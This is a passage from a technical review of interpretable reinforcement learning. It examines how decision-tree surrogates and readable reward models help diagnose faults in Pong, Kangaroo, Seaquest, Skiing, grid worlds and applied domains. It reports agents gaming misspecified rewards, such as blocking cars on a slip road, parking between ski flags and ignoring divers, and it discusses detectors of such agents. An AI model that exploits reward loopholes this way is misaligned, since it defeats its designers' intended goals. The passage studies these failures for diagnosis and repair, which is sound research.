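The edit works so easily because the two heights are nearly equal in ordinary play, so a threshold that suits one suits the other. This also makes the original rule hard to interpret. The SCoBot's rule compared the two paddles, but none of the six tests in this program does, and three compare the agent's paddle with the ball. The two networks may have learned different things, or the fitting may have picked different features from a pair that almost always agree. The program's trouble in LazyEnemy shows that the program relied on the opponent, but not how much its network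 did.

The edit also changes only the program. If someone went on using the network, it would play exactly as before.

### Kangaroo: punching monkeys

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo on the bottom floor of a building. According to the game's documentation, she is trying to reach the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Punching monkeys also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. They attribute this to the reward function, which they say gives more total reward for punching than for climbing to the joey.

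The rules were less important in Kangaroo than in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with a path through the tree, but anyone watching the game could see that the kangaroo never climbs. Kohler and colleagues noticed that the joey was not among the most important features of their Kangaroo program, then watched the program and its network play and saw both fighting monkeys. The missing feature was a reasonable cause to look, but it was weak evidence by itself, since good rules can leave out a feature that earns reward.

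To repair the objective, Delfosse and colleagues describe adding a reward based on the distance to the joey. In their code, this reward follows the route through the building. On the bottom floor, each step right earns a small reward and each step left incurs an equal penalty. The directions reverse with each floor up to the top, where the joey is on the left. Moving up also earns a small reward. The guided SCoBots completed the level every time, while the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots never did.

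The scores make the diagnosis less certain. The guided agent, which climbed, scored 4,050, and the unguided agent, which punched monkeys, scored 2,777. If these are the game's own points, as the comparison with human players implies, the guided agent collected more of the original reward. In that case, the unguided agent was not maximising its reward function. It may have learned to punch the monkeys because they were nearby and never found the higher-scoring route, which would be a failure of training.

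A pixel agent did reach 13,297 on an older version of the game with different training settings, but Delfosse and colleagues don't describe how it played. If it stood at the bottom and punched, the reward function does favour punching. If it rescued the joey again and again, the reward function matches the intended goal better than they assume.

The form of the extra reward also leaves open whether it changed which behaviour is best or only helped the agent find the way. Walking back and forth on one floor earns nothing overall, because each step back cancels a step forward. This is close to potential shaping, with progress along the route as the potential. Exact potential shaping can help an agent find a good route but cannot make climbing optimal if punching was optimal before. The reward in Kangaroo leaves out the discount factor and lets the kangaroo keep what she has earned when she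 dies, so that guarantee does not apply.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra reward either, because Delfosse and colleagues also gave the guided agent fewer features and actions, pruning those they thought unimportant. Testing an agent with the pruning but without the extra reward would have shown how much each contributed.

### Skiing: a repair that needed repairing

In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags on the way down a slope. The game takes away points as time passes and adds a large reward at the end that depends on how many pairs the skier passed between. This expresses the intended goal reasonably well, but an agent has to learn that the reward at the bottom depends on what it did much earlier. Pixel agents and unguided SCoBots didn't learn this and scored worse than random play. This was an ordinary failure to learn, and it was visible from the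 scores without reading any rules.

Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags, to encourage the agent to ski between them. This reward was misspecified, and the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They then added a second reward for speed, and the agent reached an average score of −6,530, about 83% of the way from random play to the human score. Readable features made both rewards easy to write, but did not help anyone foresee that the first would lead the agent to stop.

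### Seaquest: leaving the divers behind

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among sharks, enemy submarines and divers. According to the manual, the aim is to retrieve as many divers as possible. Kohler and colleagues saw that neither their network nor its program brought divers back to the surface. They blame the reward function, which they say gives reward for killing enemies but not for each diver saved.

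They inserted one line at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The line overrides all the other rules and sends the submarine up whenever the position recorded for the first diver is above zero. The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. That is a large change for one line, but the measure requires saving only one diver, while the goal in the manual is to save as many as possible.

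The edit's success doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because the edit would have worked just as well if the reward function were sound and the agent had failed to learn from it. Kohler and colleagues cite the manual for the aim of the game but not for the scoring. If the game gave a bonus for surfacing with a full load of divers, for example, the reward function would cover rescues after all. The agent might then have missed the bonus because it comes late and only after several pickups, as the skier missed the reward for the flags. Retraining the agent with a changed reward function would be a better test.

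The edit also leaves the reward function unchanged, so a new agent trained on the same game would have no more reason to surface with divers than the first one had.

Someone who had only the program might have missed the fault. Two tests in the original 32-node program involve divers, and both compare a diver's height with a shark's. A reader could take this to mean that the agent looks after the divers. Other tests are even harder to interpret, such as one that subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. As in Kangaroo, watching the agent play was the simpler way to see what it was neglecting.

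### A grid world where nothing moved

Marton and colleagues tested whether a decision tree could reveal goal misgeneralization in DistShift, a small grid world with a goal square and lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent was rewarded for reaching the goal square, so the reward function matched the intended objective. The tree, trained with SYMPOL, was the agent itself, so there was no surrogate to check.

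The agent saw a three-by-three patch of squares and solved the task consistently. Its tree contained a much simpler strategy than finding the goal. The agent kept the square on the left empty, which in this layout amounts to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. The rules did not use the goal's location or include a way around lava that blocked the path.

Marton and colleagues then placed the goal and the lava at random, and the agent got stuck. They retrained it on random layouts, and the new agent solved the altered grids. Its tree had rules for avoiding walls and lava and for recognising the goal and walking into it. They show both outcomes as example routes on a grid, which don't indicate how often each agent succeeds. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes the same case and result.

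The fault was in what the agent had learned, and the repair changed the training conditions, as in CoinRun. The designers of DistShift built it to test for this kind of failure, so the possibility of a problem was known before anyone read the rules. The tree added an exact description of what the agent had learned. Moving the goal once would have been enough to expose the problem in this grid, although Marton and colleagues argue that noticing it without a readable policy would take outside tools or complex test cases. They needed to move the goal anyway to confirm what they had read.

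### Altered games as a test

A rule is useful for diagnosis when it predicts how the agent will fail. The rule "lines up with the opponent" predicts that the Pong agent will miss the ball in LazyEnemy and where its paddle will be when it does. The paddle's position is a better test of the rule than the miss, because an agent can lose points in an altered game for many reasons.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied such tests much more widely, using HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In the LazyEnemy variation, it reads the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, it keeps the opponent still by overwriting the opponent's height with the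 previous value.

Most of the variations make a game easier. Earlier studies made games harder, so an agent might have done worse only because of the added difficulty, which can't explain worse performance on an easier game. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a motorway, all the cars stand still. A version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and coconuts, which makes the way to the joey safe. A version of Space Invaders shifts the player's shields by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice.

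Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with several algorithms on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. Every kind of agent did significantly worse on the variations as a whole. SCoBots lost the least, about 20% of their score after adjustment for random play and human performance. Agents trained with the IMPALA algorithm still scored above the human level on average. Changing how an agent represents the game or how its network is built made more difference than changing the training algorithm.

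To check that the variations were easy, the researchers recruited 128 people, each of whom practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. They conclude that people adapt far better than the agents. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they had more practice before the altered game than before the original and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' policies were fixed.

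These results make it likely that faults like the one in Pong are common, but a drop in score doesn't identify the fault. The Freeway agent might have learned to time its steps by the traffic, or it might respond oddly to cars that never move. In Kangaroo, an agent that earned its points by punching would score less without monkeys even if it had learned exactly what it was rewarded for. How often it reaches the joey would be a better measure than its score. Rules can help researchers choose which explanation to test, and SCoBots come with rules, but the 20% is an average over games and doesn't identify which of their rules failed.

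### How much the cases establish

Of the five faults, only the one in Pong was unknown until somebody read the rules. The faults in Kangaroo and Seaquest were visible in play, the one in Skiing was visible in the score, and the researchers were already looking for the one in the grid world. The evidence for the repairs is stronger than the evidence for the discoveries, because most of the repairs changed the behaviour as intended, but a repair can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

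All the agents also had unusually clean descriptions of their surroundings. For the Atari games, software read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the features were accurate and already had names. Delfosse and colleagues also tried a less accurate detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. But this test used the neural version of the agents, so it doesn't show whether the opponent's paddle would still have shown up in a tree fitted to noisy features.

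People had also chosen the relations. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them and left only the objects' own properties, the trees did worse in six of the nine games. The suspicious rule in Pong used the vertical distance between the paddles. Without that relation, a tree would have had to approximate the distance with many tests on the paddles' vertical positions, and the pattern would have been harder to spot.

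The researchers who read the rules had built the agents themselves, and they knew the games and what a good player would do. An outsider with an unfamiliar task, such as an engineer reading the tree of a power-grid agent, would have less to compare the rules with. The Atari studies are also not independent of each other, as Kristian Kersting co-authored the SCoBots, INTERPRETER and HackAtari papers.

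None of these studies counts false alarms, which are rules that look wrong but are harmless. In Kohler and colleagues' Freeway program, the most important feature is the chicken's vertical speed. They list this among the clear cases, but a suspicious reader might conclude that the agent ignores the cars and try to repair it. Measuring how often such suspicions are right would require giving readers an unlabeled mix of sound and faulty agents and comparing their verdicts with tests on altered games.

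## How changing the reward changes the rules

In the Atari cases, researchers started from one agent's rules and worked back to a fault. A designer who has the resources for more training can also train agents on several reward functions, distil each agent into rules, and compare them.

### The comparison

The method has five steps:

1. Fix the environment, the training algorithm, the size of the network and the amount of training.
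2. Write two or more reward functions that differ in one respect, such as the weight of a penalty.
3. Train agents on each reward function.
4. Distil every agent with the same method, features and size limit.
5. Compare the features that the surrogates use, and check any difference on the agents themselves.

Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot raises the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 10, and the new tree sends the robot home at 35% charge instead of 20%. The battery and CART are the same for both trees, so the higher penalty is the most likely cause of the change. A single tree would not show whether its threshold came from the reward, the battery or the way CART chose its splits.

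Partial identifiability is also less of a problem, because the designer knows both reward functions and only wants to learn what each produces. It matters more if someone tries to identify an unknown reward by finding a known one that yields the same tree.

Comparing two agents' trees doesn't cancel every error. When two features nearly always agree, CART may use one in the first agent's tree and the other in the second's. Agents with different policies also visit different states, so their trees come from different records. Querying both agents on the same states avoids this second problem. *SR-Reward* (2025) trained one door-opening agent on the environment's own reward and another on a learned reward, then compared their actions on the same observations from 50 recorded runs. The actions matched closely, which is better evidence of similar behaviour than the agents' similar returns.

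The algorithm has to stay fixed because it also affects the surrogate. The LunarLander tree that earned only 45.6% of its agent's return copied a DQN agent, while Qian and colleagues report 81.8% for the tree of a PPO agent. If the two agents had also been trained on different rewards, no one could tell whether the algorithm or the reward caused the gap.

### An invented example with mud

An agent can reach its goal by a short route of 4 steps or a long one of 7. In some episodes the short route crosses 2 muddy cells, and the agent can see this before it sets out. The long route is always dry. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and a further −w for each muddy cell, with no discounting.

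On a muddy day the short route has a total penalty of 4 + 2w and the long one has a total penalty of 7, so the long route is better only when w exceeds 1.5. The table's last column is for an error-prone, Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1.

| w | Cost of short route with mud | Best route with mud | How often the error-prone agent takes the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Short | 5% |
| 1 | 6 | Short | 27% |
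| 1.4 | 6.8 | Short | 45% |
| 1.6 | 7.2 | Long | 55% |
| 3 | 10 | Long | 95% |

For any w below 1.5, the best agent's tree is a single leaf, "short route". Above 1.5, it becomes

```
if mud: long route
else: short route
```

A designer who raised the penalty from 0 to 1.4 would see no change in the tree and might conclude that the reward doesn't account for mud. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 adds a split, and raising it further to 100 changes nothing else. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) makes the general point that multiplying every reward by a large positive number has no effect on behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it substantially.

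The error-prone agent responds to the penalty more gradually, but its tree would show the change from 5% to 45% only if the leaves included action probabilities.

The critical weight is the number of extra steps divided by the number of muddy cells avoided, here 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If the map also had a place where one extra step avoided two muddy cells, the critical weight there would be 0.5, and the trees for w = 0.2, 1 and 2 would all differ. A designer can therefore make the rules reflect smaller changes in the reward by adding situations with different trade-offs.

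### Repeated training runs

At w = 1.6, an agent that takes the muddy route loses only 0.2 per muddy episode. Some training runs may stop before the agent has learned to avoid that route, so agents trained on the same reward can end up with different rules. A designer needs several runs per reward to distinguish this variation from the effect of changing the reward.

Suppose a feature's importance is 0.42, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.35 in four runs with one reward, and 0.30, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.34 in four runs with another. The means are 0.40 and 0.36, and the difference of 0.04 is smaller than the range within either set (0.10 and 0.14). Someone who trained only one agent per reward might have seen the importance fall from 0.42 to 0.30, or rise from 0.38 to 0.44.

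Four runs can't rule out a small effect either. If the true difference were 0.04 and the runs varied this much, the designer would need roughly 27 runs per reward for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Refitting the tree to one agent is no substitute for more runs, because it tests only the surrogate.

### A pair of rewards that should agree

The other control is a pair of reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. In the mud example, a potential of −4 at the start and 0 at the goal adds 4 to the total reward for either route, whatever the potentials in between, so the critical weight is still 1.5. If learning succeeded for both rewards, their trees should agree, apart from arbitrary choices between equally good actions or interchangeable features. If the trees differ more than trees from repeated runs with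 the same reward, the difference reflects something other than a change in the best policies.

One likely cause is the speed of learning. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, averaged over 40 runs, rewards designed to suit the learner's current policy led to optimal behaviour significantly faster than other designs. After the same amount of training, one agent may therefore have finished learning while the other has not.

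Changes that look harmless can also alter the task. In the mud example, adding 1 to the reward for every step removes the penalty for walking, so the agent avoids mud at any w above 0. The same addition is harmless if every episode has the same length, because it raises every policy's total reward equally.

### Pan et al. and the size of the network

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of rewards that are wrong in different ways. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID response and blood-glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each misspecified reward and scored them on a matching "true" reward for the intended goal.

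Some rewards gave the right quantities the wrong weights. Others used a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, and in five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden.

In one case of sudden change, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all traffic. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Large networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. This left the passengers in those cars stuck, but it raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down.

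These thresholds are network sizes, with the reward unchanged, whereas the threshold in the mud example is a penalty weight. A designer who compared rewards using small networks would find a sensible merging rule and miss the fault, so the comparison needs networks of the size intended for use.

Only one of the four wrongly weighted rewards caused the true reward to drop as the networks grew, compared with four of the other five. This fits the mud example, in which a wrong weight does no harm unless it crosses a critical value. But Pan and colleagues did not vary the weights step by step, so they could not locate such values. In Riverraid, longer training also lowered the true reward under a wrongly weighted reward that had seemed harmless across network sizes.

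Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing them with a trusted one. Their detectors measured how far the two agents' action probabilities differed in states that the suspect agent visited. The chance that a detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one ranged from 45% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Such a comparison can show that two agents act differently, but not which features explain the difference. Pan and colleagues called for better interpretability methods to catch such changes in behavior early. Researchers in several applied fields have since compared reward designs.

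### Cyber defence: many runs, no trees

Most applied studies make only part of the comparison. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 17 works that use decision trees as surrogates, more than for any other kind of model. Researchers who vary the reward seldom distil the agents. None of the applied studies described below combines several rewards, a shared distillation method, repeated training and a shaped pair.

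Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) were the most careful about training, in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*. They trained agents to protect simulated computer networks from an attacker, with up to five rewards and 25 runs for each reward. They scored every agent by the number of compromised machines, including any that the attacker took and the agent recovered within the same step. This score doesn't depend on the training reward.

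In the simpler simulator, an agent could scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The table covers four of the rewards, for episodes of 100 steps in which the attacker moved first. The figures are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines. The last column, calculated from the reward rules, shows the score each reward would give for behaving like the agents in the first row.

| Reward per step | Restores | Decoys | Machines compromised | Reward earned | Reward for copying the first row |
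|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 100 | 0 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 68 | 32 | 9.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 88 | 12 | 4.1 | −493 | 0 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus action costs | 81 | 19 | 5.7 | −658 | −50 |

The agents in the second row earned the maximum possible reward while the attacker held many machines, so their reward was misspecified. The third-row agents' reward favoured a clean network, but they did not learn to maximise it.

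The agents in the last row placed decoys at least partly because their training failed. They earned −658, but would have earned −50 by restoring a machine at every step, as the agents in the first row did. A reader can discover this failure only by checking how much reward the agents earned. From a tree distilled from one of these agents, the reader might conclude that the agent had learned to prefer decoys because the penalty was 0.25 for placing a decoy and 0.5 for restoring a machine.

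In MiniCAGE, a more realistic simulator with 13 machines, the standard reward penalises restoring and the "clean network" reward does not. The agents with the penalty nevertheless restored more often, 86 times per episode compared with 66. They mostly restored machines in the middle of the network, while the agents without it made 63 of their 66 restores on ordinary users' machines, where the attack begins. Anyone inferring the penalty from these counts would assign it to the wrong reward. The "clean network" reward in this simulator also required the attacker to be confined to the users' machines, which may explain part of the difference.

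Bates and colleagues also came close to running the shaping control. They subtracted 1 from the "clean network" reward at every step, making it 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. All episodes lasted 100 steps, so the best policies stayed the same. In one test on ten machines, with no decoys and the defender moving first, 10 of 25 runs reached the best possible score with the original reward and 20 of 25 with the shifted one. Trees distilled from the two sets of agents could therefore have differed considerably, even though the same policies were best under both rewards.

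A wider range of shifts also affected performance at first. Bates and colleagues traced this to their version of PPO, the training algorithm, which put a single limit on the combined size of updates to the policy and to the estimates of future reward. A shift of 1 moves those estimates by up to 100 at γ = 0.99, so updating them used up most of the limit and left little room for the policy to improve. This doesn't explain why the shifted reward did better in the first test. After they separated the two kinds of update and tuned some settings, the shifted and unshifted rewards both led to the best score in all 25 runs of that test.

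### Mobile networks: trees, but single agents

*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations for two agents with different reward weights. Each agent controlled a mobile base station, dividing radio capacity among three kinds of traffic and choosing a scheduling method for each. The reward was a weighted sum of the bitrate for high-speed data, the number of packets sent by connected devices, and a penalty for queued urgent data. The weights favoured high bitrate for one agent and low delay for the other.

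Ordinary distillation failed, with sets of boosted trees choosing the same action as the agent in only 19% to 59% of cases, depending on the agent and the traffic. Even an accurate tree would have been hard to read, because the agents received nine compressed numbers instead of the original measurements.

Fiandrino and colleagues instead fitted trees to the effects of the agents' decisions. The features were the changes in bitrate, packets and queue length after an agent switched actions. The tree predicted the kind of switch, for example a new scheduling method with the same division of capacity. The high-bitrate agent made that switch in about 40% of steps, mainly to hold the bitrate steady, and seldom changed only the division of capacity. The low-delay agent made the two switches about equally often, and changing the division of capacity tended to shorten its queues.

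This difference is consistent with the rewards, but the trees describe what followed the agents' actions and can't show which measurements the agents responded to. The researchers also used agents that were already trained and don't report repeating the training. Each agent had taken 10 to 15 hours to train, after two and a half months of data collection. Without further runs, we can't tell whether the 40% reflects the reward or one particular agent.

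*SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same kind of controller, translates states and actions into symbols, partly to make agents easier to compare. For example, `inc(users, Q4)` stands for a large increase in the number of users, where Q4 is the top quarter of values. Rules written this way are easier to match between agents than rules with exact thresholds. However, the symbols hide changes within a quarter, and Q4 may mean different amounts for two agents unless both use the same boundaries.

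*SliceOps* (2023) makes the explanation part of the reward. In addition to the reward for meeting service targets, its agent receives a bonus based on SHAP importance scores, to encourage decisions with a clear link to the state. This may make the agent easier to explain, but because training rewards clear importance scores, a designer can't treat them as independent evidence about the service targets.

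### Trading, traffic, heating and medicine

The closest real parallel to the mud example comes from finance. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023) studies an agent that trades a stock to offset the risk of an option. Transaction costs reduce what the agent gains from a trade, so raising them works like a heavier penalty. When trading was free, the option's delta, the textbook guide to how much stock to hold, had the highest SHAP importance. The agent's current stock position became the second most important feature when trading was expensive.

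This makes sense, because a trader who pays for every transaction should leave a holding alone when it is close to the ideal. The scores describe the agent directly, so no surrogate could have distorted them. But comparing free trading with expensive trading can't show whether the importance rose gradually or jumped at a critical cost.

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, 2020) tests many rewards for traffic lights at one simulated junction in Greater Manchester, because earlier papers differed in too many other ways for anyone to attribute their results to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) compares four rewards with all other training conditions identical. Without any penalty for queues or waiting, the average delay was more than 50% above the 49 seconds per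 vehicle under a fixed timetable. Both studies compare how the controllers perform but not explanations of what they do. Tools for such explanations exist, and the review *The Real Deal* (2022) describes traffic controllers that researchers have distilled with VIPER or analysed with SHAP.

Heating is a useful case because its rules can change gradually. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a typical reward as a weighted sum of energy cost and discomfort, with the ratio of the weights setting the balance between them. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a very simple tree serves as the controller itself and keeps an occupied house at about 21.2°C, just above the comfort limit of 21°C.

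How such a target responds to the weights depends on the form of the discomfort penalty. Suppose each degree of warmth carries a penalty of 1. If the discomfort penalty is w for each degree below 21°C, the best target jumps to 21°C as soon as w exceeds 1. If it is w times the square of the shortfall, the best target is 1/(2w) degrees below 21°C, which is half a degree at w = 1 and a tenth at w = 5. The tree would still split on the same features but its threshold would move, so comparing only the features would miss the change.

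Medical studies have used different rewards for the same task. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reviews agents that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, another on a score for organ failure, and another on the predicted risk of death. One group noticed that its agent recommended lower doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for severely ill patients. Another group used a similar reward but also kept its agent close to what doctors had done, so a difference between the two agents' recommendations could come from either the reward or this restriction.

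## Reading a learned reward function directly

The methods described so far start from the agent and work back towards its reward. Anyone can read a reward function that a designer has written, but many goals are hard to write as a formula. Developers then often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which behaviour people prefer, and train the agent on the scores it outputs. A reward model is usually a neural network, so its rule for giving rewards is as hard to read as the agent's policy. Some researchers therefore make the reward model readable, so that a designer can look for faults before any agent trains on it.

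### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person watches two short runs of behaviour and picks the better one, which is easier than giving each run a score. If the reward model gives the two runs total rewards of R_A and R_B, the *Bradley-Terry formula* turns these totals into a prediction of the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If A's total is 3 and B's is 2, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. If the totals are equal it predicts 50%, and if A's is higher by 3 it predicts 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log P over them. In the first example, a choice of A adds 0.31 to this sum and a choice of B adds 1.31.

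The person judges whole runs, so training has to infer which steps led to the preference. If all the preferred runs share two features, the comparisons can't show which one the person cared about. This ambiguity causes most of the faults described below.

### The first reward trees

A reward tree has the same kind of tests as a policy tree, but each leaf holds a reward instead of an action. For the can-collecting robot, it could be:

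```
if battery_flat: -3
else if can_collected: +1
else: 0
```

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned such trees from about 600 comparisons per task, roughly an hour's work for one person. Their method estimates a score for each run from the comparisons, using a formula closely related to Bradley-Terry. It spreads each score evenly over the steps of the run, then grows a tree that groups steps with similar scores.

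The comparisons first came from an existing reward function. Agents trained on the resulting trees did as well as agents trained on the original reward, or slightly worse, in all four simulated tasks. When the comparisons came from 62 people instead, the trees still worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed in a maze and a driving task.

The driving task shows how a reward tree can help explain a failure. A car had to reach a goal at a random position, but it always started facing right. Goals on the right were easier to reach, so in most of the successful runs that people compared, the car drove straight ahead. The tree correctly gave its highest reward for being close to the goal. But it also penalised leaving a corridor about 3.3 units wide around the starting line, and inside the corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue call this *causal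 confusion*: the reward model rewards something that accompanied a good outcome as well as the outcome itself.

The researchers also tested a repair on the spacecraft task. One person compared runs while the agent was training, and the reward stopped updating after 100 episodes. The tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. In a second attempt, they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The new tree penalised falling faster than 0.55, and the lander touched down gently.

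### Soft trees

Bewley and Lecue's method fits the tree in several separate stages and tests one named feature at a time, so it doesn't suit images. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained the whole tree at once on the Bradley-Terry formula. To get a useful gradient, they made each split return a probability of going left:

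p(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w and b are numbers that training adjusts, and k sets how sharp the split is. Each state goes down every path at once, and the *soft reward* is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

Suppose the first split sends a state left with probability 0.9, and the next split down sends it left with probability 0.8. The leaf at the end of that path has a probability of 0.72. If that leaf has a reward of 1 and all the other leaves have a reward of 0, the soft reward, which weights every leaf's reward by its probability, is 0.72. The *hard reward* uses only the most probable leaf, so it is 1, and a reader can trace it to a single path.

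Each leaf is one of two types. Its reward either comes from a fixed list, such as 0 and 1, or can be any value between a minimum and a maximum.

### Cart-pole and silent misalignment

Kalra and Brown's clearest example uses cart-pole. The intended goal was to keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. The true reward was 1 for each step on which both conditions held and 0 otherwise. The reward model received only comparisons between runs, which a program made by adding up the true reward for each run.

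The runs came from a cart that moved at random. Such a cart nearly always drops its pole long before it reaches the end of the track, so the comparisons contained a lot of information about the pole and almost none about the cart's position. Kalra and Brown expected this bias to cause problems. They also stopped the simulator from ending a run when the pole fell, since an early ending would have revealed information about the true reward.

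The reward tree had three splits and four leaves, and its only inputs were the pole's angle and the cart's position. Kalra and Brown drew each split as a map over these two inputs. The tree had learned to give a reward of 1 when the pole was nearly upright, but no split marked the limits of the track.

They then trained agents on the tree and on a neural reward model fitted to the same comparisons. The table gives the average true reward (out of 200) over ten training runs, for carts that start near the centre and carts that start at the edge, 2.35 to 2.45 units out.

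| Start | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural reward model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| Edge | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

From the centre, the agents trained on the tree were as good as the agent trained on the true reward, or nearly so. From the edge, according to Kalra and Brown, they kept the pole up but let the cart leave the permitted stretch of track. They call this *silent misalignment*: the learned reward function is wrong, yet the agent trained on it behaves well in the usual conditions. The neural reward model had the same fault, but the researchers had to train an agent on it to find out. (Its lower score from the centre has a different cause, as three of the ten agents seem to have forgotten what they had learned.)

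Someone reading the agent's surrogate could easily have missed this fault. When started from the centre, an agent whose reward depends only on the pole and one whose reward depends on both pole and track can behave almost identically, so a surrogate fitted to either could contain the same rules. If the cart never strays more than one unit from the centre in the records, CART has no data from which to place a threshold at 2.4. Even if the surrogate did split on the cart's position, it might do so only because position helps in balancing the pole. Running the agent from the edge exposes the fault, but only if someone thinks to try it.

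The reward tree gives readers a reason to think of it if they know the track has limits that matter. Kalra and Brown knew this because they had set the limits themselves, and they didn't ask anyone else to read the tree.

### From digits to Atari

When the input is an image, a split weighs hundreds or thousands of pixels, so it can't be read as a short test. For small images, Kalra and Brown instead switched each pixel on and off and mapped how much this changed the split's probability. For larger images, they sorted many states by their probability of going left and compared the states at the two ends of the list.

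Kalra and Brown first tried this on grid worlds in which each square showed a handwritten digit and the digit's value was the reward. With digits from 0 to 3, a tree with three splits was easy to follow. One split, for example, separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke in the middle. The agent trained on the soft reward got 98% of the best possible return, and the one trained on the hard reward got 95%. With digits from 0 to 9, the figures were 97% and 93%, but the tree had 15 splits and they found it hard to interpret. The leaves in these trees could take any value in a range. Trees whose leaves were limited to a fixed list of values did much worse, at 72% and 80% in the two worlds.

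Kalra and Brown then used existing sets of comparisons for two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores for each brick hit. The reward tree instead gave higher rewards to screens with many bricks already missing, and they found no sign that it detected hits. They count this as another silent misalignment, because missing bricks and past hits are correlated and the agent's play looks sensible. The learned reward could still conflict with the game's score, because clearing the whole wall brings up a new one, so an agent might earn more of the learned reward by leaving the last brick in place.

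The reward tree learned for Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, had a more harmful fault. It gave a high reward to screens where a shot was about to hit an enemy, but no reward to screens where one had just hit. Destroying an enemy causes a yellow flash, and so does losing a life. The tree appeared to have learned that the flash was bad. Agents trained on the tree moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing, as did agents trained on T-REX, a neural reward model. Anyone watching the agents could see this misalignment, but the researchers had found it in the tree before training an agent.

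The readable version performed worst. The table gives the average score for the middle half of the results, because a few lucky runs distort the plain average. For each kind of tree, it shows the better of two training methods.

| Game | Hard tree | Soft tree | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The pattern didn't hold in one of the two ways of training on Breakout, where the hard tree beat the soft one by 16.6 to 12.8. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards change too rarely to guide learning in complicated games, while soft rewards vary smoothly and give the agent hints along the way. If a designer read the hard version but trained on the soft one, the agent would be maximising something other than the rules the designer had checked.

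### Does a readable reward explain the agent?

Kalra and Brown argue that an explanation of a policy shows what triggers an action but not why the agent learned to take it. They say a reward function gives that reason and also helps predict what an agent would do with a different body or in different surroundings. Cart-pole supports their argument, because the reward tree shows that the edge of the track didn't matter, whereas rules for pushing the cart left or right would reveal little about this.

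But a readable reward doesn't show what an agent will learn from it. CoinRun is one example, and Bewley and Lecue's driving task, which used a reward tree, is another. The tree gave its highest reward for reaching the goal, so a reader would expect the car to go there, perhaps by an odd route. The agent they examined learned within 50 episodes to avoid two penalised regions. It then explored less and mostly settled for moderate rewards elsewhere. Its visits to the goal rose until about episode 700 of 1,000, then fell.

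Even if training succeeds, a reader has to work out which behaviour earns the most reward, and this depends on the environment. The flag reward in Skiing surprised even the people who wrote it.

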